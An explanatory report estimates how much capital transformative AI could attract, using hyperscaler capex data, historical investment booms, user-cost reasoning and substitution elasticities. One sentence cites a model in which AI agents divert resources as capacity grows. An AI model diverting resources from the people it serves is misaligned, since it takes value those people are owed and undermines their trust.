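# Is AI investment small relative to its potential? Estimating how much capital transformative AI would attract

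## What does it mean to say that AI investment is small?

AI investment is what the world spends in a year on chips, data centres, power supply and research for artificial intelligence. In 2026 it is roughly a trillion dollars. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that capital spending alone will exceed a trillion dollars. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data-centre fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

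Some economists think this is reckless. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, call the boom a financial bubble because they find the revenue needed to justify the spending implausibly large. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, expects the productivity gains from AI tools to disappoint, which would end the boom even without its current credit and energy troubles. Many professional investors are uneasy too. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, reports that a record net 38% of fund managers told Bank of America in November 2026 that companies were overinvesting in AI.

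Others consider the same spending tiny. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, for the research group Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) compared it with the pay of all the world's workers, on the order of $50 trillion a year, and concluded that investment was probably too cautious. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, estimates that the world will need to invest almost $5 trillion a year, according to Ono (2026) in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*. Son has a financial interest in this view, since SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI by July 2026, but his argument can be checked independently.

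The two camps disagree less about the spending than about what to compare it with.

### Three yardsticks

Son compares AI investment with the income that AI could eventually earn. He forecasts that AI-related industries will make up about 20% of world output by 2040, and he calls $5 trillion a year "a rounding error" next to that. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* points out that the argument depends on the forecast being right. Even if it is, $5 trillion a year may be a sound investment but is too large to be a rounding error. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, will be $126 trillion in 2026. A fifth of that is about $25 trillion, so $5 trillion would take 20 cents of every dollar AI earned. If world output keeps growing until 2040 at the pace the IMF projects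 up to 2031, the figure falls to about 11 cents.

Potlogea and Ho's comparison with pay is of the same kind. It rests on the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of land, machines, buildings and patents. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) defines it as employees' pay, including employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's earnings that rewards their own work. The share was 53.0% of world output in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, and has fallen since; Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* gives 52.3%, from a 2024 report by the International Labour Organization. Applying the lower share to the IMF's figure for 2025 gives about $62 trillion, so the round figure of $50 trillion is, if anything, low. Transformative AI, meaning AI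 able to do most economically valuable work, could in principle compete for much of this pay.

Comparing AI investment with AI's eventual income is easy, but it is a poor basis for decisions because it ignores when the income arrives, what it costs to earn, and which companies receive it. Investment can be a small fraction of that income and still lose money for every investor.

Investors therefore need a different benchmark, the level of investment that would be most profitable for them. Spending below that level is private under-investment. Investors reach it by funding every project expected to return more than it costs, and no others, where the cost includes what the same money could have earned elsewhere. Bernstein and Cummings apply this test when they ask how much revenue the hyperscalers would need.

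AI investment can also be small relative to the level that would be best for society. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy that AI gradually automates, calculates that level by assuming that a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximize the value of people's present and future consumption. No company has that aim. If other people receive much of the benefit from a company's research, the company will do less research than the planner would want, a shortfall economists call social under-investment. Companies can also invest more than would be best for society. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), adding AI capacity also increases the amount that AI agents divert, and under certain conditions a small coordinated cut in capacity leaves people better off.

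Older investment booms show that an investment can greatly benefit society while losing money for its investors. Britain's railway mania and the telecoms boom of the 1990s left behind infrastructure that lasted for generations, as Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) notes, but ruined the people who paid for it. So Bernstein and Cummings could be right that investors will regret the AI build-out, and Potlogea and Ho, whose claim comes from the planner in *GATE*, could also be right that the world should be building more.

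### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Even after we choose a standard of comparison, arguments about how much money is in AI go wrong when one side cites a company's valuation and the other cites its spending. A bakery is a small, simple example that includes all the relevant quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | The bakery this year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | What the business spends in the year on things that last | $20,000, on a new oven |
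| Capital stock | What all its lasting equipment is worth at the end of the year | $88,000 |
| Valuation | What a buyer would pay for the whole business | $400,000 |
| Revenue | What customers pay in the year | $300,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | Revenue minus what the business buys in from other firms | $180,000 |

Investment is a flow that adds to the capital stock. The bakery began the year with equipment worth $80,000, which lost $12,000 of its value through wear and age. The new oven added $20,000, so gross investment was $20,000 and net investment was $8,000. The valuation reflects what buyers expect the bakery to earn, so it could double on news of a housing estate next door without any new investment. The bakery's contribution to GDP is smaller than its revenue because it spent $120,000 on inputs such as flour, electricity and rent, which GDP already counts as the output of other firms.

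The figures can differ widely even for a single company, such as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Global Rift, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was almost $17 billion, and it had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about a decade. None of these figures measures a year's AI investment. The commitments seem closest, averaging about $50 billion a year, but large parts of them are payments to Google and Amazon for the use of data centres. The equipment in those data centres already counts as Google's and Amazon's investment, so adding Anthropic's commitments would count it twice.

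Most analysts measure the yearly flow of AI investment by the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on long-lived equipment and buildings. This measure is usable, but the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that it includes spending unrelated to AI, and that the headline figures are harder to interpret because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres.

"Contribution to GDP" can mean the value that AI companies add by selling their services, but in news about the AI boom it usually means investment. An article from the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, describes how researchers in St. Louis split AI's contribution to growth into information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction, all of which are forms of investment. Measured this way, spending on data centres, hardware and networking came to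 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A country's GDP also excludes what other countries make, so a dollar spent on imported chips raises investment without raising domestic output. Nvidia's output is especially hard to capture in official statistics because it designs chips that other firms manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that these statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States and have understated the country's growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

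### What a dollar of equipment has to earn

The bakery's $20,000 oven has two yearly capital costs. The first is the required return, which is what investors demand for putting money into a project of that risk, say 10%, or $2,000. The second is depreciation, which is the value the oven loses each year as it wears out or becomes outdated, say 15%, or $3,000. Together they make up the user cost of capital, which is 25%, or $5,000 a year. If the oven brings in less than that each year after flour, wages and power, the owner would have done better to invest the money elsewhere.

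AI equipment loses value faster than ovens do. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology companies generally expect their chips to earn revenue for five or six years. If the chips lose value evenly over that time, they lose 17 to 20% of their purchase price each year. To also provide the same 10% return, each dollar spent on chips must earn 27 to 30 cents a year on top of running costs.

AI models go out of date much faster than the chips they run on. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 leading model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. But the market grew about twelvefold over the same year, so a version still on sale at the end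 typically earned almost as much in dollars as before. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and large firms with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. Still, Zhang and colleagues calculate that net investment in model versions is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment, which means that most of what developers spend on new versions replaces value that the old ones have lost.

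To judge a whole project and not a single year, investors use net present value: the worth today of everything the project will bring in, minus its costs, with later sums discounted at the required return. At 10%, a receipt of $110 next year is worth $100 now. The most profitable level of investment is the one at which the next dollar has a net present value of zero. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, write the same condition in yearly terms:

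expected earnings of the last dollar of capital = required return + depreciation

The word "expected" matters a great deal in that line, because nobody knows what AI capital will earn.

### A bet that usually loses

If a project costs $1 and has a 10% chance of paying $30, and otherwise pays nothing, its expected payoff is 0.1 × $30 = $3. That is three times the cost, although the investor loses the whole $1 nine times in ten.

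Suppose the investor can choose how much to put in, and the project has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, a second dollar would add $15 to the payoff and a third would add $8. The second dollar is therefore worth $1.50 on average and the third 80 cents, so the best stake is $2. Someone who stakes $1 has invested too little, but will still probably lose the dollar. So a forecast that AI investors are likely to lose money doesn't prove that they are investing too much. A crash wouldn't prove it either, because a bet like this usually fails even when the stake is right.

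Wachter and Wachter build this reasoning into their condition for the best level of capital. If a boom has probability *p* and would multiply the earnings of existing equipment by *m*, expected earnings are today's earnings times [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *m*]. With a 10% chance of a fivefold rise, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. A company with a user cost of 28 cents on the dollar should then keep buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns only 20 cents in ordinary conditions. That equipment earns less than its user cost nine times in ten, but it earns a full dollar in the boom, which brings the average to 28 cents.

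The example makes the bet look better than it would be in reality, for at least two reasons. First, it leaves out time. If the $30 arrives after ten years, the expected $3 is worth $1.16 today at a required return of 10%, but only 97 cents at 12%, which is less than the $1 invested. Second, it leaves out how bets combine. A fund with twenty unrelated bets of this kind has only about a one in eight chance of losing all of them. But AI data centres are likely to succeed or fail together, so spreading money among them protects investors much less, and investors may demand a higher return for bearing the risk.

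The incentive to invest also depends on who collects the $30. Value capture is the part of AI's benefit that its makers and owners receive as income. If they capture only a third, the successful project pays them $10 and the expected value of their first dollar is $1. They then have no reason to invest, even though that dollar's expected value to society is still $3.

Steve Kaplan used the same reasoning when the University of Chicago's business school polled finance experts on whether AI investment endangers the wider economy. He agreed that it probably does, but called the balance of risk and return "extremely favorable" because the expected benefits are so high, according to Chicago Booth Review. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about whether to invest, because they may differ on the probability of success and the size of the payoff. If success pays $30 for each dollar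 invested, a 10% chance of success returns $3 on average, but a 2% chance returns only 60 cents.

### Ways of estimating the right level

Economists and forecasters compare AI investment with its potential in several ways. One is to start from the AI output share, the part of total output that the AI sector might produce, and use value capture and user cost to estimate how much capital that income could support. Growth models such as *GATE* solve for the best path of investment directly, usually from the planner's point of view. Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, assuming that companies' current spending is sensible and inferring what future would justify it. Bernstein and Cummings take the spending as given and calculate the break-even revenue, the yearly income needed to cover the investment's costs and the required return. Others infer investors' expectations from share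 prices and interest rates. All these methods require an estimate of current spending.

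## How much is being invested in AI, and did forecasters expect it?

The best records of AI investment are the accounts of five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter compiled the companies' capex from annual reports and managers' forecasts to investors. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. By June 2026, the companies were planning to roughly double it. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

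| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October guidance) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |
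| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | – | 3.4% |

The October column comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' results. Amazon and Alphabet each plan to spend about $20 billion more than in the June column. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The four companies expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion, up from $690 billion in June. Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to about $795 billion. Goldman Sachs puts the total for the five companies at $800 billion, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026).

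The extra spending hardly changes the share of GDP, because the American economy also seems to be larger than the $31.5 trillion Wachter and Wachter assumed for 2026. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, equates $840 billion a year with about 2.5% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $34 trillion. The five companies' $795 billion is still 2.4% of that.

The companies' figures in the table aren't perfectly comparable. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2025 figures miss months when spending was growing fast. Microsoft and Meta also count some leased equipment as capex, while the other three don't. Wachter and Wachter judge these differences small compared with the growth, which is reasonable given that the total has quintupled in four years.

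The 2026 figures also depend on spending in the three months to December, which the companies have not yet reported. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet their guidance, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the final three months, up from $51 billion in the previous three, and Meta $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion. Either could fall short. Amazon could overshoot its guidance by Fitzgerald's count, because he includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), while the guidance covers only cash spending.

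Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's 2027 spending from signed contracts, leases that had not yet begun and targets for new capacity, because there was no formal guidance for that year when they wrote. Their $285 billion estimate for Amazon, for example, rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. In October Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars, almost exactly the June estimate for the same companies. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five, slightly above the Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion.

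### Why published totals differ

Other published totals are much larger. The market-research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Gartner, another research firm, forecasts worldwide AI spending of $4.05 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). The table compares these forecasts with gross world product, using the IMF's projection of $126 trillion for 2026 and assuming growth of 4% in 2027.

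| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | Share of gross world product | 2027 | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | All capex of five US companies | $0.80 trillion | 0.6% | $1.20 trillion | 0.9% |
| TrendForce | All capex of nine US and Chinese companies | $0.96 trillion | 0.8% | $1.53 trillion | 1.2% |
| Gartner, infrastructure | World spending on AI infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | 1.2% | $2.40 trillion | 1.8% |
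| Gartner, total | Infrastructure, software, services and smaller categories | $2.75 trillion | 2.2% | $4.05 trillion | 3.1% |

TrendForce's forecast includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and Goldman Sachs's does not. This would account for most of the $160 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2026. The gap doubles in 2027, so TrendForce must expect either very rapid growth in China or faster growth in America than Goldman Sachs does.

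Both leave out smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter counted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and four "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI computing: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda. Together these five spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Adding those sums to the hyperscalers' capex does not double-count spending, because a hyperscaler that rents capacity from a neocloud records the rent as a running cost. Capex also misses some equipment at the large companies. Oracle's figure excludes chips that customers bring to its data centres or pay for in advance. Meta is funding only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two sites in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

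On the other hand, much of the hyperscalers' capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51 billion went to its cloud business, AWS, and the rest to other parts of the company, which include warehouses and delivery. The cloud businesses also run many ordinary websites and databases. A crude correction is to subtract the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom, which leaves about $640 billion for 2026. This assumes that none of the 2022 spending was on AI, which understates AI investment, and that ordinary spending has not grown since, which probably overstates it.

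Gartner's total is larger mainly because it includes what customers pay for AI. In its 2027 forecast, services account for $746 billion and software for $649 billion. Adding these to infrastructure spending can count the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI research tool, the tool's maker pays $60 of that to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $40 of it on servers. The law firm spent $100, but a total covering all three transactions comes to $200. Only the $40 is investment in lasting equipment. Gartner's infrastructure figure is closer to capex, but it covers all buyers worldwide and may also include rent for computing, which would again count some servers twice.

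Gartner puts spending on AI-optimized servers, a narrower category than capex, at $528 billion in 2026 and $957 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure happens to equal TrendForce's figure for the capex of nine companies in 2026, but the two cover different spending in different years. Gartner also attributes part of the growth in infrastructure spending to higher server prices, so doubling spending buys less than twice as many chips.

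### Which share of GDP?

The 2.4% in the first table is five companies' worldwide spending divided by the output of one country. Wachter and Wachter call the ratio approximate for this reason. Some of the data centres are in Ireland or Malaysia, and some of the money pays for warehouses.

National accounts avoid both problems, since they record what all businesses invest inside the United States. Furman's $840 billion comes from this source and covers data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. It's slightly larger than the five companies' worldwide capex, and the two only partly overlap. Some of the spending would have happened without AI, so to analyse the boom Furman counts only the amount above the 2015–2022 trend. That excess reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $440 billion a year. Epoch AI used a similar method to get 1.4% for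 the first quarter, adding data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment to above-trend spending on computers.

So AI investment is 2.4% of US GDP on one measure and a little over half that on another, though there is no real disagreement about the facts. The lower figure better measures how much the boom has changed what Americans spend their money on. The effect on American output is much smaller. Furman assumes the US imports three quarters of the additional equipment and buildings by value, including nearly 90% of the computers. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the extra investment raised GDP by about 0.3%.

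To judge whether AI investment is small relative to what AI could earn, we should compare it with the world's output, because AI could compete for wages in Germany and India as well as in Ohio, and the hyperscalers sell to all three. AI investment in 2026 is between about 0.5% and 0.8% of gross world product. The low figure is the spending of the five American companies minus what they spent in 2022, and the high figure is the total spending of TrendForce's nine companies. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the range will rise to between 0.8% and 1.2%. None of these figures includes the pay of AI researchers, which is also a form of investment, so the true share is probably towards the top of the range.

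### Railways, telecoms and AI

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates the cost of building the data centres now planned in the United States, allowing for projects that are never finished. In his central case, the country invests $10.3 trillion in buildings, power supply and computing equipment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. These figures are from the September 2026 version and differ somewhat from those in the March draft.

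| Boom | Period | Average share of US GDP, September | Average share of US GDP, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, central projection | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | 2.8% |
| Railways | 1870–1890 (from 1865 in March) | 2.24% | 2.4% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 0.8% |

The March draft also put electrification at 1.1% between 1905 and 1925 and the interstate highways at 1.6% between 1956 and 1973. AI has the highest figure in both versions.

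Unlike the figures for past booms, the AI figure is mostly a projection. The five companies' capex was 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and will be about 2.4% in 2026. If it reaches 3.4% in 2027, it would still have to average about 4.4% from 2028 to 2032 for the eight-year average to reach 3.63%. Spending so far is clearly larger than in the telecoms boom and roughly level with the average year of railway building.

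The historical figures are also uncertain. In an October interview reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled them on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. The telecoms share, which covers 1996 to 2003, rose by more than a third between his two drafts. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between booms therefore mean little.

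*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, an investor's blog post, puts railway investment at 6.0% of GDP at its peak in 1870, far above Van Nieuwerburgh's average for the period, and telecoms investment at 1.2% at its peak in 2000. Wachter and Wachter put the telecoms peak at about 1.5%. AI investment has passed the telecoms peak on either figure, but it would have to more than double from its 2026 level to match the railway peak. This is consistent with Goldman Sachs's claim that, on consensus forecasts, capex in 2027 will take a larger share of GDP than any technology boom since the railway expansion of the late nineteenth century.

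In all these shares, a dollar of chips counts the same as a dollar of railway track, though chips wear out or become outdated much sooner. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years.

The difference can be large even over a short boom. Suppose that track and data-centre buildings both last 40 years, that servers last six, and that everything loses value evenly. After spending $100 a year for eight years, a railway company would own track worth about $730. A data-centre company with Alphabet's mix of spending would own assets worth about $480, because its oldest servers would be worthless and many of the others nearly so. Scaling Van Nieuwerburgh's shares by the fraction of the $800 that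 remains reduces the AI share from 3.63% to about 2.2%, and the railway share from 2.24% to about 2.0%. Measured by the value of the remaining assets, even the projected AI boom is about the size of the railway boom, and the data-centre companies must keep spending heavily to maintain that value.

### What earlier forecasters expected

Some of the best-known early forecasts were of the cost of a single training run, the computation that produces one AI model. They are easy to confuse with forecasts of the whole industry's spending, which is far larger. A data-centre campus using one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and the industry builds many campuses. A training run might occupy one campus for three months, after which the campus is free for other work. If the campus has to earn about 25 cents a year for each dollar invested in it, the run costs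 about $2.6 billion, a sixteenth of the price of the campus, plus power and staff.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra (2020) assumed that the most expensive single training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that spending on one run would eventually level off at about 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Public estimates for the most expensive runs up to 2025 are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so her path was about right or somewhat high. Her ceiling would be about $340 billion today, and it has barely been tested because no run has come anywhere near it. The five companies' capex is already more than twice that amount, but this doesn't refute the ceiling, which applies to one run and not to the whole industry.

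Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tied spending to what AI can do. In his model, investment grows at a moderate pace until AI can perform enough valuable work for investors to "wake up", and then grows faster. The forecast is hard to score by year because it depends on AI's capabilities rather than on dates. The five companies' capex did grow faster each year, by 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and about 110% in 2026, which fits the model. But investors could have woken up for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind a rival, and rising chip prices would also speed up the growth in dollars.

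Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the clearest early forecast for the whole industry. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he put AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and forecast about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. His 2026 figure was too low, since five American companies alone will spend about $795 billion that year, or $640 billion after subtracting a crude estimate of their ordinary business spending. His growth forecast was much closer. He expected spending to grow 3.3-fold in two years, and the companies' total capex grew 3.5-fold. Much of the error in his 2026 figure may therefore come from what he counted as AI investment in 2024.

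Forecasts from banks and investors did worse, even though they were more recent. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that meeting the hyperscalers' additional computing needs would take about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. TrendForce's growth rates imply that its nine companies spent $465 billion in 2025. On its forecasts, they will have spent about $2.95 trillion from 2025 through 2027, passing Morgan Stanley's total a year early. Subtracting $155 billion a year for ordinary business leaves about $2.5 trillion, so Morgan Stanley's total would hold only if spending collapsed in 2028.

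*Just how much are we spending on AI?* made a larger error. It took OpenAI's plan to spend $295 billion in 2030, assumed that OpenAI would be 30% of the market, and calculated that the whole industry would spend $983 billion that year. TrendForce's nine companies will come within 3% of that figure four years early. The post started from a generous estimate of $500 billion for 2024, more than twice the five companies' capex, so its forecast implied growth of only 12% a year.

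Even forecasts made during 2026 have been too low. In February, the investment firm Apollo Global Management expected 2026 hyperscaler capex of about $646 billion, or 2% of US GDP, according to Fortune (2026). That is 12% below what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft now plan to spend, or 19% below if Apollo meant to include Oracle. Wachter and Wachter's June forecast of $755 billion is about 5% too low.

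Like the outside forecasters, the companies underestimated how much they would spend. In January 2026, the four companies' plans came to about $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, which gives no annual figure. By October, the total had risen by about 14%. Analysts who base their forecasts on the companies' guidance will repeat its errors.

Forecasts of the industry's spending erred on the low side, while Cotra's figure for a single training run was, if anything, too high. This does not establish that current forecasts are also too low. The predictions all cover the same few years of one boom, so their errors amount to a single surprise, and forecasters who kept raising their estimates during the telecoms boom eventually overestimated. Low forecasts also don't show that the spending was wise, since a company's unexpectedly high spending can be a mistake.

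Forecasters have adjusted their expectations. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds almost $100 billion. Goldman Sachs expects spending to beat the consensus by less than it did in recent quarters, and capex growth to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027. The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 also stopped rising in October, when the top of the range fell from $745 billion to $740 billion.

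## How much income could AI earn, and how much capital would that support?

Forecasters who call AI investment tiny are usually comparing it with the wages AI could earn. Potlogea and Ho reason that AI able to do all human work would capture much of the world's wages, and that this income could justify huge upfront spending to reach it sooner. They use a round figure of $50 trillion a year for world wages, but the total is closer to $62 trillion on recent figures.

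But AI would not automatically earn that sum. Suppose AI can do half of the work by value, or $31 trillion worth, because the rest requires physical work or a human presence. If competing suppliers offer it at 30% of what people charged, the same work brings in $9.3 trillion and AI's customers save the other $21.7 trillion. If the lower price then leads customers to buy twice as much, AI earns $18.6 trillion. These numbers are illustrative, but each step changes the answer by a factor of two or more.

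### From wages to AI income

Estimating the range of tasks AI could do is the least certain step. For their $50 trillion figure, Potlogea and Ho assume that AI can eventually do everything. But they list the unknown cost of automating physical work, which needs robots, among the reasons investors might hold back. Without robots, AI competes only for the pay people earn by thinking, writing and talking.

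The price of AI labour depends on what it costs to supply. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) roughly estimated that hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, and a best guess for the brain is about 3 × 10²² a year. If investors require a 15% return and the hardware loses 25% of its value each year, owning it costs $6,000 a year plus electricity. Wachter and Wachter put the yearly output of an average cognitive worker at $175,000, so competition could push the price of such work down by more than 90%.

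That estimate assumes AI software is as efficient as the brain, so the true cost could be many times higher. Chips may also stay scarce for years, which would let their owners charge much more than cost during that time.

Users and AI suppliers divide the gap between $175,000 and $6,000. If many suppliers compete, nearly all of it goes to users. A supplier without close rivals could keep most of it by charging just under the human wage, but at that price it would sell less work and need fewer data centres. Keeping more of the gap therefore raises a supplier's income from each unit of AI labour, but does not necessarily raise the amount of equipment worth building.

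Total output can also grow, and then AI's income need not come out of anyone's wages. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here L counts people and AI workers together, K is other capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. If output starts at 100, workers receive 70. Adding one AI worker for every human worker, and changing nothing else, raises output to 162, because 2^0.7 is 1.62. Labour still receives 70%, or 114, so people and AI earn 57 each. AI's income is about four fifths of what people used to earn, but only 13 of it is income that people have lost, and the other 44 comes from new output.

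In this example, each worker's labor is worth less because twice as many workers share the same buildings and machines. If investment expands those too, output can keep pace with the number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that at $15,000 per AI worker, an economy that saves about a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. AI could therefore earn more than $62 trillion, though falling prices could also make it earn less.

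### Why a cheaper product can earn less

Whether a lower price raises or reduces AI's income depends on how readily buyers switch to AI's output from other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to everything else. When σ is the same at all prices, output follows a constant-elasticity production function:

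Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

X is the AI sector's output, N is everything else and a is a fixed weight. Buyers who get the most for their money then divide their spending like this, with c a constant:

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = c × (price of AI ÷ price of everything else)^(1 − σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is positive, and spending on AI shrinks relative to other spending as AI gets cheaper, because buyers don't buy enough more of it to offset the lower price. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, and AI's share of spending rises towards one as its price falls towards zero.

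In the table below, AI starts with 20% of spending in an economy with output of 100, so it earns 20. Its price then falls relative to everything else. The output and income figures assume a fixed amount of resources that can move freely between the two sectors.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | AI output share after a 90% price fall | AI output share after a 99% price fall | Total output after a 90% price fall | AI income after a 90% price fall |
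|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 7% | 2% | 134 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 9% | 4% | 138 | 13 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 158 | 32 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 71% | 96% | 280 | 200 |

If AI is a poor substitute for other inputs, a tenfold fall in its price makes the economy a third richer but halves the AI sector's income. The same fall multiplies that income by ten if AI is a good substitute.

The shrinking share in the top rows is the Baumol effect. For example, tractors and fertilizer made food cheap, but people did not eat ten times as much, so farming became a small part of rich economies while spending on health care and teaching grew. The economist William Nordhaus used the same dividing line at σ = 1 to test whether computing was leading towards runaway growth. If computing and other inputs are good substitutes, computing's share of the economy should keep rising.

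The row for 0.61 corresponds to the default setting in *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, where ρ is −0.65. That value describes substitution between different tasks. An AI system and a person doing the same task can be near-perfect substitutes even when the task is a poor substitute for other tasks. For example, an AI system may well replace a human legal researcher, even though cheap legal research does not replace a court hearing.

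AI can therefore increase its share of spending on work by taking over more tasks, even if each task's share falls as it gets cheaper. Suppose all tasks carry equal weight, ρ is −0.65, and AI does its tasks at a tenth of the human cost. If AI does a fifth of the tasks, it receives 9% of the spending. Its share rises to 29% if it does half the tasks and 78% if it does nine tenths. If AI's cost falls by another factor of ten, its share when it does half the tasks drops from 29% to 14%.

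Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined these two forces in a 2018 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarize. The model can explain why labour's and capital's shares of income stayed fairly stable through long periods of automation. It also allows for nearly complete automation with only modest growth, because the few tasks left to people limit total output. The case for a very large AI income is therefore strongest if AI can do nearly all tasks. If a tenth of tasks still require people, much of the gain may go to the people who do them.

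### What the low estimates imply

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has made the best-known low estimate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain equals the fraction of tasks affected times the average cost saving on those tasks. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade, and took the average productivity gain from AI tools to be about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because companies also add equipment, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

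How much AI would earn in that world depends on whether it assists workers or replaces them. A business won't pay more for a tool than the tool saves it. If the 0.66% saving applied to the whole world's output, it would be worth about $0.8 trillion a year at the end of the decade. That would be the most AI suppliers could earn from assisting workers, and they would earn less if users kept part of the saving.

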